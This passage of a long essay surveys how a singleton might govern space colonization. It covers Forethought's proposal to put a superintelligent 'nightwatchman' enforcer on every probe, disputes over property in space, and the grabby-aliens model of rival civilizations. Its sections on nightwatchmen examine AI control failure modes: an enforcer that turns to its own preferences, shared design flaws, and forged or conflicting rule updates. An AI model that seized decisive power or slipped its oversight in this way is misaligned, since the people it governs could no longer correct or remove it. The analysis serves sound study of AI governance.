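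A weakness of the plan is that its probes do nothing during most of the journey. A different kind of probe might collect matter on the way, copy itself in flight, and arrive at every part of a galaxy at once. If somebody launched one of these 10,000 years after the ordinary probes, at the same speed, an ordinary probe would reach the galaxy first but have only 10,000 years to spread from its landing point. In that time it could cover at most about 4% of a disc as wide as the Milky Way, and the later probes would take the rest.

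The travelling probes might also carry whole societies, which could improve their engines on the way. Speeding up from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light would save about nine million years over a billion light-years (ignoring the expansion of space). These societies would copy themselves many times before they arrived, so selection would act on them again, and they would burn much of the matter they passed.

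This may not be practical, because a probe that collects matter has to bring it up to its own speed, which takes a huge amount of energy. Reaching 99.9% of the speed of light takes 3.5 times as much energy as reaching 99%, and detours to collect fuel would cancel the gain in speed if they made the route 1% longer. But if such probes are possible, launching from home keeps the colonies uniform only if the government can stop everyone else from launching them.

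*Space races*, a report from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, finds that when two groups of the same species race to settle the universe and can see what the other has, the group with more resources completely pre-empts the other. A small group breaking away from the singleton would therefore know in advance that it could not win. The report also finds that it is effective to settle nearby systems slowly first, then use their resources for fast launches to distant ones. A singleton that did this would add only one more copying step, but it would also give its nearest colonies the means to launch probes of their own.

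### A police force on every ship

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes sending enforcers with the colonists. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government whose only functions are to protect people and their property and to enforce contracts.

Forethought, a research organisation, starts from the premise that punishment fails over long distances. If one civilization conquers a galaxy, its neighbours may take millions of years to find out. Each would then rather strengthen its own defences than send a punitive expedition. Forethought also cites the writer Kevin Kohler's point that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to the nearest star takes 17 times as long.

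Under the proposal, every probe that left the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI, called the nightwatchman, to enforce a universal code in the colony the probe founded. The code would require colonists to respect property rights and forbid them from destroying the universe or creating astronomical amounts of suffering. The colony would otherwise govern itself.

The rule could exempt very slow probes and those that cannot copy themselves, since they pose no threat. But the nightwatchmen would have to be ready before anyone launched a probe that could win a race for territory or cause a galaxy-wide catastrophe, because nightwatchmen sent later might be unable to catch or overpower a rogue colony. Forethought would therefore consider delaying expansion until people had thought carefully about the rules, and perhaps until technology had nearly stopped advancing, so that the designers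 knew which dangers to guard against.

Inside the colony, the nightwatchman would keep a decisive advantage over everyone else. This advantage should be easy to gain, because the colony starts as a single probe, but it may be harder to keep, because the colony's industry could grow a billionfold and the nightwatchman's strength would have to keep pace. The nightwatchman might have to monitor industrial growth and the creation of new superintelligences, and ensure that each new superintelligence either shared the nightwatchman's aims or could not interfere with it. The nightwatchman or a trusted delegate would probably also audit how people used computers, since a computer full of suffering minds may look much like any other from outside.

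The nightwatchman would also control departures, allowing a probe to leave the colony only if it carried a copy of the nightwatchman and obeyed any limits on wasteful racing. The code would then spread as fast as the colonists did, leaving no unguarded colonies for selection to favour.

If one colony escaped, the limits on racing would handicap all the others. A rogue lineage that travelled even 1% faster would eventually enclose the law-abiding ones. The nightwatchmen could suspend the limits when they saw the rogue lineage coming, but a colony 1,000 light-years from a front moving at 99% of the speed of light would have only ten years' warning.

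This is one reason Forethought asks for "100% reliability", meaning that the expected number of failures over the whole future should be far below one. With a million settled stars in each of a billion galaxies, there would be 10¹⁵ nightwatchmen. Keeping the expected number of failures to 0.01 would require each to have at most a 10⁻¹⁷ chance of ever failing. Forethought hopes to achieve this with backups, error correction and formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. Such a proof can rule out a large class of bugs, but not errors in the specification itself.

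### Contracts, taxes and switching off

The nightwatchmen could also make long-distance agreements possible. In Forethought's example, Earl lives on Earth and wants someone to run software copies of him. Andy lives in the Andromeda galaxy and wants as much pleasure in the universe as possible. They agree that Earl will use some of his resources to produce pleasure and Andy will run copies of Earl. But Earl can't tell from a distance what Andy's computers are doing. If Andy cheats, the news takes more than two million years to reach Earl, who keeps his side of the bargain all that time without getting the copies he was promised.

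If two parties in different places both choose to make a contract binding, the nightwatchman in each place checks the local party and makes them comply. Neighbouring colonies could use the same service to divide territory or limit weapons. Forethought suggests, more tentatively, that nightwatchmen might collect taxes for public goods such as scientific research and defence against aliens.

The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once colonists had settled every reachable star and cosmic expansion had carried the galaxies out of contact, because a catastrophe in one galaxy could then no longer reach the others. Forethought thinks the vast majority of lives might come after this point, in which case only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance.

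Forethought admits that switching off the nightwatchmen would end their protection against astronomical suffering. Galaxies held together by gravity, such as the Milky Way and Andromeda, also pose a problem because they never lose contact, so their nightwatchmen would have to keep running indefinitely or leave the galaxies exposed to each other.

### Who would own the stars

Forethought found the idea of nightwatchmen in "Space Governance Plan", a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. That scenario, released in July 2026, recommends an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The supplement mentions nightwatchmen in passing, as a way to stop colonies from seizing resources that belong to others. Forethought also credits an earlier forum comment by Avi Parrack, who imagined a capable but "verifiably restrained" system of enforcement, and says that people at the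 Future of Humanity Institute had thought along similar lines.

In the scenario's epilogue, people receive claims to resources in space and may sell them, so some end up buying other people's galaxies. According to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, the supplement discusses making owners wait before they can sell, though it calls this somewhat paternalistic. It also discusses releasing the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on.

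The critique objects that this would still permanently fix the distribution of wealth that existed when AI arrived. How long someone can live ultimately depends on how much usable energy they have, so the owner of 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as the owner of one. The critique compares tradable claims to the vouchers that ordinary Russians received for shares in state companies after the Soviet Union fell. Most people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. The critique suggests instead forbidding sales altogether, or allocating only the first 1,000 light-years now and leaving each further shell of the same thickness to a later competition or civic process. One reader replied that people could defeat such a process by making copies of themselves.

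Staged allocation also has a deadline, which depends on how fast the ships travel. Because messages overtake ships, the home government can decide who owns a system after the settlers have left. For a system 10,000 light-years away, ships travelling at half the speed of light leave the government 10,000 years after launch to decide, while ships travelling at 99% of the speed of light leave it about 100.

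Property rights would address a conflict that value locking does not. The two identical star-collectors would want the same stars even if their goals never changed. If their claims were settled and each had an enforcer beside it, neither could take the other's share. But this protection would last only as long as the enforcers stayed loyal. *On owning galaxies* argues that it would be absurd to trust a vastly superhuman AI to respect human ideas of property. Even if many such AIs upheld one another's property rights, humans would not be parties to their agreements.

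The other rules need exact definitions too. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a reader quotes the supplement as saying that even advanced AI might need "non-trivial reflection" to settle what counts as torture or slavery. One of the scenario's authors replies that AIs might become good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all such problems, but that making them that good may be very difficult. Other readers argue about whether a short list of rules is enough. A ban on slavery and torture would not stop a believer from telling an AI assistant to keep him faithful to his religion forever, and the practice might spread as a sign of devotion. One reader suggests a further universal rule that nobody may make a permanent commitment without some awareness of what it rules out.

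### Whether separate enforcers still make a singleton

Bostrom's definition calls for a single agency at the highest level, but this scheme puts an enforcer at every star. No nightwatchman commands the others, and none can consult them in an emergency. The closest of Bostrom's examples of a singleton is a universal moral code, which also has no ruler. Together, the nightwatchmen would stop every challenger, protect the division of territory and perhaps collect taxes, which covers most of what he requires of a singleton. They would enforce only a short code, but a singleton doesn't have to regulate much.

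The scheme is weaker when something new comes up. Suppose colonists discover, long after departure, how to draw energy from the black hole at the centre of the galaxy. Nobody has a claim to it and many colonies want it. The nightwatchmen have no rule for dividing it, and agreeing on one could take 150,000 years. The nightwatchmen would act as one agent only on questions the founders had settled or that could wait.

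That may be enough for Bostrom's original purpose, which was to protect leisure and consciousness from competition between groups. Under the nightwatchmen, a colony could be inefficient and still keep its stars, because nobody could seize them and its claims would not depend on getting there first. Competition inside the colony would continue, but a local government could restrain it without outside help. This assumes that the code assigns unclaimed systems in advance. If it only protected whoever landed first, efficient colonies would still get most of those systems.

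### Bad rules and unwelcome surveillance

Forethought regards its proposal as a lock-in event. A code that is too broad and too hard to change could block moral and social progress, but if it is too narrow or too easy to change, rogue colonies will find loopholes or rewrite it. Forethought thinks the scheme may involve close to the least lock-in that would avoid catastrophe. The alternatives it mentions are having an AI make all the important decisions in every star system, and giving up on diversity by turning everything into matter that produces pleasure.

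Founders might also have to put political bargains into the code. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a similar guardian for the Earth. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the guardian would warn Russia that the invasion could not succeed and, if necessary, destroy its weapons without hurting anyone. The essay accepts that the founders might need exceptions, such as one for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, to get the great powers to agree. A later agreement could remove such an exception on Earth, but removing it would take far longer if every probe carried a copy.

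Testing the rules within the solar system first would catch some mistakes. A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggests increasing everyone's resources tenfold at a time and watching what goes wrong at each step before anybody leaves. This seems sensible, but the solar system is only light-hours across, so the trial would not show how the rules work when a reply takes centuries.

Surveillance would have to be fairly extensive. A nightwatchman has to detect any attempt to build a superweapon, launch a starship or weaken its oversight, and it might need to monitor every large industrial facility. Forethought accepts that this may make the future worse for people who value privacy or self-determination. It proposes stricter surveillance for more dangerous activities, so that a few people might evade galactic taxes, but nobody could work on vacuum decay undetected.

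Forethought would not trust any present government with such power, because tools for finding terrorists can also find dissidents. It expects that engineers will eventually be able to build AI systems that provably do only a narrow job. If they cannot, Forethought would probably oppose the scheme. The whole proposal depends on this demanding condition. A nightwatchman that started to enforce its own preferences would be a dictator that nobody in the colony could remove, and the neighbours would be light-years away.

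### One design or many

Identical nightwatchmen would share any flaw, and because they have a decisive advantage over every colony, that flaw could be fatal to every colony. Using different designs that enforce the same code would prevent this. But Forethought points out that having more designs makes it more likely that at least one is flawed, and a single flawed design might let a colony destroy everyone within reach.

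Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, and that each design guards an equal share of the colonies.

| Number of designs | Chance that every colony has a flawed nightwatchman | Chance that some colonies do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 9.6% |
| 100 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 63% |

The best number of nightwatchman designs depends on what a flaw in a design would do. If it makes nightwatchmen oppress their own colonies, having many designs is safer, because most colonies will escape the flaw. If it lets colonists trigger vacuum decay, having one design is safest, because a single failure anywhere is enough to allow it.

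A singleton might avoid the choice by putting several designs in each colony. Suppose every colony has the same three designs, any two can overrule the third, and none can overpower the other two. The system fails only if at least two designs are flawed, which has a probability of about 0.03%. That is better than one design on both counts. But the figure assumes that flaws are independent, and today's AI models tend to make the same mistakes even when different companies build them.

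### When the rules change

Forethought wants nightwatchmen to accept updates from legitimate authorities. If everyone votes for a new prohibition, every nightwatchman should adopt it. If somebody discovers a new way to destroy the universe, every nightwatchman should learn to watch for it. Forethought doesn't expect to need many of these warnings, because scientists would probably have found the real dangers before the first probes left.

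A warning about a doomsday device that nobody had foreseen might arrive too late. Suppose a colony at the centre of the Milky Way discovers such a device and immediately broadcasts a warning. The average colony is about 33,000 light-years away. If each of 100 billion colonies has a one-in-10¹⁵ chance per year of independently inventing the device and using it, there is a 96% chance that at least one does so before its warning arrives. Reducing that to 1% would require an annual chance per colony of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The broadcast is also dangerous, because any colony that could read it would learn how to build the device. The local enforcers would need a code that nobody else could break for tens of thousands of years.

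They would also have to recognize a forged update. A digital signature can show that a message came from whoever holds the right key, but not that the holder is still a legitimate authority. If a dictator seized the capital 40,000 years ago, a colony 50,000 light-years away cannot know it yet. Its nightwatchman could require signatures from many distant places before changing anything, which would make updates safer but slower. Eventually cosmic expansion would cut the farthest colonies off from the centre, and they would have to keep the last version they received.

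Probes would also spread outdated rules. If a probe leaves at 99% of the speed of light and the government issues an update 1,000 years later, the update needs another 99,000 years to catch up. In the meantime, the probe may land and found several colonies under the old rules. This delay is fairly harmless if updates are numbered and every nightwatchman gives way to one with a higher number.

Two versions of the rules are harder to reconcile when neither is simply older. A galaxy-wide vote would take so long that the founders might let each region pass its own emergency rules. Suppose that one region forbids all research on strange matter and another allows it under supervision. A probe from the first region then lands in a system that the second has already settled. The nightwatchman on board and the one already there both have orders to keep a decisive advantage in the system, and they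 cannot both obey. If space is defence dominant, the resident would probably win, but the two regions would have learned that their enforcers were rivals, and the nightwatchmen would have restarted the competition they were supposed to prevent.

The founders could reduce this risk with a rule for merging versions. The simplest rule would let updates add prohibitions but never remove them. Two nightwatchmen who met could then combine their lists, and every copy that received all the updates, in any order, would end up with the same list. The code would also need a fixed rule for settling competing property claims, such as honouring the one with the earlier date, because a star cannot belong entirely to two colonies. But since prohibitions could never be removed, mistaken ones would be permanent. If frightened colonists in one region outlawed all research in physics, the ban would spread at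 the speed of light, and no later vote could repeal it.

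## Alien civilizations as rivals from outside

A singleton can ban launches, lock its colonists' values or put an enforcer on every probe because every possible rebel starts out within its reach. An alien civilization starts outside that reach and may grow for billions of years before the singleton learns that it exists.

### The exception to permanent stability

Finnveden and colleagues expect a dominant institution to defeat any challenger at home. It could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered its people and any disloyal machines, and use them to watch for weapons programmes, rival institutions and unauthorized launches. Aliens are the main exception, because they might already be stronger than the institution at first contact. Finnveden and colleagues list only two other limits on how long the institution could stay in power: running out of usable resources, and a physical event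 that disrupted the whole universe.

Bostrom counts aliens against a singleton only if they are within reach, but expansion can bring them within reach. Two civilizations that set out today at half the speed of light would each cover up to 8.3 billion light-years, so they could meet if they started less than 16.6 billion light-years apart. Each could be a singleton for billions of years and stop being one when they met, unless one could overpower the other.

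### The grabby aliens model

Whether a singleton will ever meet a rival depends on how common expanding civilizations are. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimate this from a few facts about the Earth and the sky. They consider "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a steady speed, visibly change the space they hold, and lose it only to other grabby civilizations. A civilization like ours, which sees an untouched universe, cannot arise inside such a territory.

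They start from a model that the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. Suppose that life has to pass *n* "hard steps" to reach our level, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If a step takes *a* years on average, the chance of completing it within *T* years is about *T*/*a*. The chance of completing all *n* steps in order is then about

*T*ⁿ/(*n*! × *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *a*ₙ).

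If advanced life requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance of producing it. Cancer researchers use the same hard-steps model, because human cancer typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations in a single cell.

The Earth's history gives a rough estimate of *n*. On the rare planets where life completes every hard step in time, the steps and the period left over at the end all have the same average length, however difficult each step is. The Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. Setting 5.4/(*n* + 1) equal to 1.1 gives about four steps. Setting it instead to 0.4, the approximate number of billions of years between the Earth becoming habitable and life appearing, gives about 12. Hanson and colleagues take six as their middle estimate and treat anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

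These numbers make humanity look early. Most stars are smaller than the Sun and last longer, some about 2,000 times as long. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable 100 times as long as Earth has a trillion times the chance of producing advanced life, so nearly all such life should arise in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of it would appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

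They propose a deadline for civilizations to arise in empty space. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, nobody can arise in empty space after that, so any civilization that finds itself there must have come early. The future takeover removes the later civilizations that would otherwise make humanity's date look unusual, but it cannot cause humanity's early arrival.

The model has three numbers to fit, including the power *n* and one that sets how often grabby civilizations appear. To estimate the latter, Hanson and colleagues assume that humanity's date is a typical one for such a civilization to begin, whether or not our descendants become grabby.

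The remaining number is the speed of expansion, which Hanson and colleagues infer from the absence of visible alien civilizations. If we ignore the expansion of space, light from a civilization that starts a billion light-years away reaches us after a billion years. If the civilization spreads at half the speed of light, its ships arrive after two billion years, so we could watch it coming for a billion years. At 0.9*c*, we could watch it for only 110 million years. Slow civilizations would probably be visible by now, and astronomers see none, so Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby aliens, if they exist, expand at more than half the speed of light.

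They estimate that grabby civilizations already hold 40–50% of the universe's volume, that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The table shows two of their scenarios, assuming that our descendants expand too.

| Chance that our descendants have met aliens | Expansion at 0.5*c*, *n* = 6 | Expansion at 0.75*c*, *n* = 12 |
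| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | within 19 million years | within 6 million years |
| 25% | within 490 million years | within 190 million years |
| 75% | within 2.2 billion years | within 880 million years |

Given the paper's figure for galaxy density, a civilization expanding at half the speed of light could reach about five billion galaxies if there were no other civilizations. Even 30 million galaxies is less than 1% of that. If the model is right, a singleton would meet other civilizations long before it came near the causal horizon.

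### Objections to the model

The astronomer David Kipping criticized the model in a video, and Hanson replied in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*. Kipping objects that nobody knows whether hard steps exist. He also thinks it simpler to suppose that planets around small red stars cannot produce creatures like us, in which case humanity may not be especially early. Hanson and colleagues had considered a version of this in which no planet is habitable for more than ten billion years. With six hard steps, humanity still falls in about the earliest tenth of civilizations, but a one-in-ten coincidence would be weak support for a claim about the whole universe.

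*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) questions whether explaining the timing of human origins requires hard steps. It offers an alternative in which the evolution of humanlike beings is more predictable, but does not claim to refute Carter's model.

However, aliens would not be rarer without hard steps. Hanson points out that if intelligence usually arises on planets like ours, and such planets are not extremely rare, the observable universe should contain an enormous number of intelligent species. The empty sky would then mean that almost none of them ever become visible from a distance, which he considers very bad news for our future. A less gloomy possibility is that most of them don't want to expand.

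Kipping also complained that no experiment could refute the existence of aliens who travel at close to the speed of light. Hanson answered that humanity will learn from its own engineering how fast it is possible to travel. That engineering would test whether such speeds are possible, but not whether any aliens travel at them.

### The case that nobody is within reach

Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in 2018 that humanity may well have no alien rivals. Ivliev (2026) summarizes their result in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, writing that the biological uncertainties are so large that we could plausibly be alone, or nearly alone, in the observable universe.

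Multiplying together best guesses for each stage in the origin of life hides the possibility that the observable universe contains no other civilizations. As a simplified example, suppose it is equally likely to contain a million others or none. The average is 500,000, which suggests a crowded universe, but there is still a 50% chance that nobody else is there.

Tristan Cook combined the two approaches in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. He began with probabilities similar to those of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, then updated them on the fact that humanity exists at this date and sees no grabby aliens. The answer depended on how he reasoned from our own existence:

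- The self-indication assumption favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. With it, Cook was almost certain that there will be many grabby civilizations in the region that we could affect.
- The self-sampling assumption treats us as a random pick from whichever observers exist, and gives a hypothesis no credit for containing more of them. With it, Cook was about 85% confident that there will be none.

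In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, Hanson replies that Cook's starting probabilities strongly favoured short-lived planets. They gave the longest habitable lifetime of any planet a median of about ten billion years, while Hanson puts the median lifetime of planets at 5,000 billion. Cook himself found that grabby aliens would be likely, even under the self-sampling assumption, if we were certain that advanced life can arise around long-lived stars. Much of their disagreement is therefore about small stars, which astronomers can study, although observations won't settle the philosophical dispute over which of the two assumptions to use.

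*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) presents a simpler model without hard steps. Kipping assumes only that each galaxy has some constant chance of producing an expanding civilization or swarm of machines, which then spreads at a fixed speed and prevents new observers from arising wherever it reaches. If an average of *X* such expansions would have reached a given galaxy by now, the chance that none has is *e*⁻ˣ.

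Alien civilizations expanding at a tenth of the speed of light would have filled half the universe by today if about one galaxy in a million had ever produced one. Near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough.

The formula also suggests that only a narrow range of *X* leaves the universe partly full. The universe is 1% full when *X* is 0.01, half full when it is 0.69, and 99.9% full when it is 6.9. A roughly 700-fold increase in how often expansions start therefore takes the universe from nearly empty to nearly full, and our uncertainty about the origin of life spans a far wider range. Without further argument, it would be quite a coincidence if the universe were about half full, as Hanson and colleagues estimate.

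Kipping shows how the self-indication assumption could supply that argument. Few observers exist if civilizations are rare, but if civilizations are common, their expansions soon leave no room for new ones. The number of observers in empty space is largest in between, when the universe is about 63% full. Kipping presents this as a rough calculation, and anyone who rejects the assumption can reject the result.

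### What an empty sky can tell a singleton

A singleton might hope that its telescopes would settle whether it had rivals. Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, calculates how much they could tell it. If expanding civilizations hold a share *h* of the universe and all spread at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, the chance of seeing at least one is

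1 − (1 − *h*)^(1/*v*³ − 1).

With alien civilizations occupying half the universe, the chance of seeing one is 99% if they expand at half the speed of light, 23% at 0.9*c* and 2% at 0.99*c*. An empty sky is therefore good evidence against civilizations that expand slowly, but almost no evidence against very fast ones.

All this assumes that aliens visibly change their galaxies. Ivliev expects advanced civilizations to expand quietly, through small robotic probes that would be hard to notice from afar. Hanson and colleagues also allow that astronomers may have overlooked subtle changes, in which case we could no longer infer from the sky how fast aliens expand. A singleton might not discover quiet aliens until its own probes reached an occupied galaxy.

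### How two expanding domains meet

Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out the geometry of a meeting between two expanding civilizations. He assumes both expand at the same speed, each galaxy belongs to whoever reaches it first, and neither side wants to share or fight. The border should be thin, because probes could fill a galaxy much faster than they could cross to the next one.

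If the older civilization has already spread one billion light-years when the younger one sets out, and both then expand at the same speed, their fronts meet at points one billion light-years farther from the older civilization's home than from the younger one's. These points form a hyperboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that curves around the younger civilization and opens away from the older one. If the two had set out together, the border would be a plane halfway between them.

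A neighbour that starts expanding earlier harms a civilization less than one that expands faster. A faster neighbour can eventually enclose the civilization, but one with only a head start leaves it free to expand on the side facing away from that neighbour.

The latecomer can still lose most of what it could have had. The table applies Olson's formula to a civilization that sets out as soon as it sees a rival begin to expand three billion light-years away.

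| Speed of both civilizations | Final volume without a rival (cubic billions of light-years) | Final volume with the rival | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3*c* | 530 | 290 | 55% |
| 0.5*c* | 2,440 | 860 | 35% |
| 0.75*c* | 8,230 | 1,350 | 16% |
| 0.9*c* | 14,200 | 910 | 6% |
| 0.99*c* | 18,900 | 120 | 0.6% |

The losses are heavy at high speed because the rival's ships follow close behind its light. At 0.9*c*, they have already covered 2.7 billion of the three billion light-years when the latecomer first sees them set out, so the two fronts meet only 150 million light-years from the latecomer's home. Better engines on both sides help the latecomer up to about 0.75*c*, but beyond that they help the rival more.

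Greater distance from a rival gives little protection. Olson finds that moving the rival from just outside our own supercluster of galaxies to eight billion light-years away changes the latecomer's final volume by less than about a factor of two over a wide range of speeds. Two rivals can also block the latecomer in every direction if both appear three billion light-years away, 90 degrees apart in the sky, and all three civilizations expand faster than about 0.76*c*.

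Olson's assumption that nobody fights would be reasonable if defence dominance holds between galaxies. Hanson and colleagues leave open whether civilizations that meet will fight or keep a peaceful border. They also mention a civilization that sets off vacuum decay soon after it arises. Enforcers in every colony could stop a singleton's own citizens from doing this, but they could not stop aliens.

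### Why one meeting is not selection

Aliens would be a poor substitute for rival colonies as a source of the competition a singleton lacks, because selection needs many contests with real consequences. Under the grabby aliens model, a singleton would typically wait hundreds of millions of years for its first contest, and until then its ability to compete with aliens would have no effect on what happened.

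If a singleton has a 1% chance of breaking up in any million years, its chance of still being united after a billion years is about one in 23,000. Aliens who arrive at that point may easily defeat the fragments, but their arrival cannot have made the breakup any less likely, because until then nobody had lost a galaxy to them through disunity.

Selection might still occur among civilizations across the universe. Those that expanded fast and stayed effective would hold more galaxies than those that fell apart early. But this selection would happen only once, because afterward no empty galaxies would remain for the winners' descendants to settle. It could determine which kinds of civilization hold most of the universe without improving any of them.

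Selection could begin after contact, along borders that might last for a very long time. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson expects grabby civilizations to conflict directly at their borders and to compete more widely over the culture of the next hundred billion years. Military selection would require territory to change hands, which a strong advantage for defenders would prevent. Cultural selection seems more likely, because ideas and settlers might cross borders that armies could not. It would start in colonies at the border, which would already have spent hundreds of millions of years without such selection.

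### Preparing for a rival nobody has met

Expecting a rival can change behaviour long before one arrives. If the singleton in the example took the prospect of aliens seriously enough to cut its risk of breaking up from 1% to 0.01% per million years, it would have a 90% chance of still being united when it met them. Unlike selection, this requires foresight. Somebody has to believe in the danger, work out what would help, and persuade others to commit resources to it.

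Belief in an alien threat may be hard to maintain, since Hanson expects doubters to stress the lack of solid proof that grabby aliens will ever appear. A singleton could avoid having to persuade anyone again by including preparation for aliens among the goals it locks into its colonies, but it would then have no way to learn that its preparations were wrong. Selection eliminates armies that lose, but a plan for an imagined war can stay in force untested for a billion years. A government could also use the alien threat to justify almost any power it wanted.

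Arming frontier colonies against aliens could also cause the breakup that the singleton was trying to prevent, because armed colonies would be harder for the capital to control.

Alien rivals are also a poor reason to hurry, much weaker than the possibility that human competitors will leave first. Suppose rivals surround a civilization, leaving it a region about 500 million light-years in radius that contains about a million galaxies. If everyone expands at half the speed of light, waiting a million years lets each rival's front advance an extra 500,000 light-years, which moves the eventual border 250,000 light-years closer to home. The civilization loses about 0.15% of its final volume. If it waited a thousand years to test locked minds or debate property rules, it would lose a thousandth of that.

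### A civilization that stays at home

A government that banned all expansion would delay contact with aliens, though not by a great deal. If it would have met them after a billion years by expanding towards them, they would instead reach its home after a little over two billion.

By then, a civilization that used the energy of only one star would be far weaker than its neighbours, which might have millions of galaxies. Even if conquering a star system takes 100 times the resources its defenders have, an attacker that used the energy of 100 stars could defeat it. It would survive only if its neighbours did not want its star or if it had something to offer them. Settling the Milky Way and then stopping would make it about a hundred billion times stronger, and its farthest colonies would still be near enough to exchange messages with home indefinitely.

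A government that fears expansion also has a reason to stop its neighbours from expanding, so an alien singleton can be a rival without expanding itself. Hanson speculates that if any UFOs are alien craft, which few readers will find likely, their makers may have banned expansion among themselves millions of years ago and come here to impose the same rule on us.

### Whether colonies would face aliens together

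An expanding singleton would meet aliens at its edge, far from its centre. At the galaxy densities Hanson and colleagues use, a territory of 100,000 galaxies has a radius of about 230 million light-years, and one of 30 million galaxies about 1.5 billion. News of first contact would take at least that many years to reach the home galaxy, so the colonies that made contact would have to decide on their own whether to trade, fight or give way.

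The colonies would have some reasons to help one another. Colonies with the same locked values would lose something they cared about if any of them fell. A radio warning would also arrive before the invaders. If an alien force advanced at half the speed of light from a border 500 million light-years away, the home galaxy would receive the warning 500 million years before the force arrived. At 0.9*c*, the warning time would be about 55 million years.

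Colonies in the same cluster of galaxies could reinforce one another within tens of millions of years, but fleets from the far side of the territory would arrive much too late. A border colony might have more everyday dealings with aliens six million light-years away than with relatives a hundred times farther off. If the border colonies also paid for all the defences that protected the interior, they could find a separate peace with the aliens attractive.

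Separate treaties with aliens could divide the colonies. Suppose colonies on one side ally with one alien civilization, colonies on the opposite side ally with another, and the two civilizations are enemies. Each group made a sensible choice and neither could have consulted the other in time, but their treaties now oblige them to fight each other. A rule set before departure could prevent this, for instance by forbidding any colony to promise military help to outsiders, but it would have to cover aliens the founders knew nothing about.

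Alien civilizations would face the same light-speed delays. Unless the aliens had found a way to stay united, the singleton's border colonies would be dealing with local groups that could not speak for the rest of their species. Olson suggests that a superintelligence that had formed a singleton with a simple goal might behave uniformly and predictably. If so, colonies anywhere along its border could expect the same terms, and an alien singleton might be easier to make peace with than a fragmented alien civilization.
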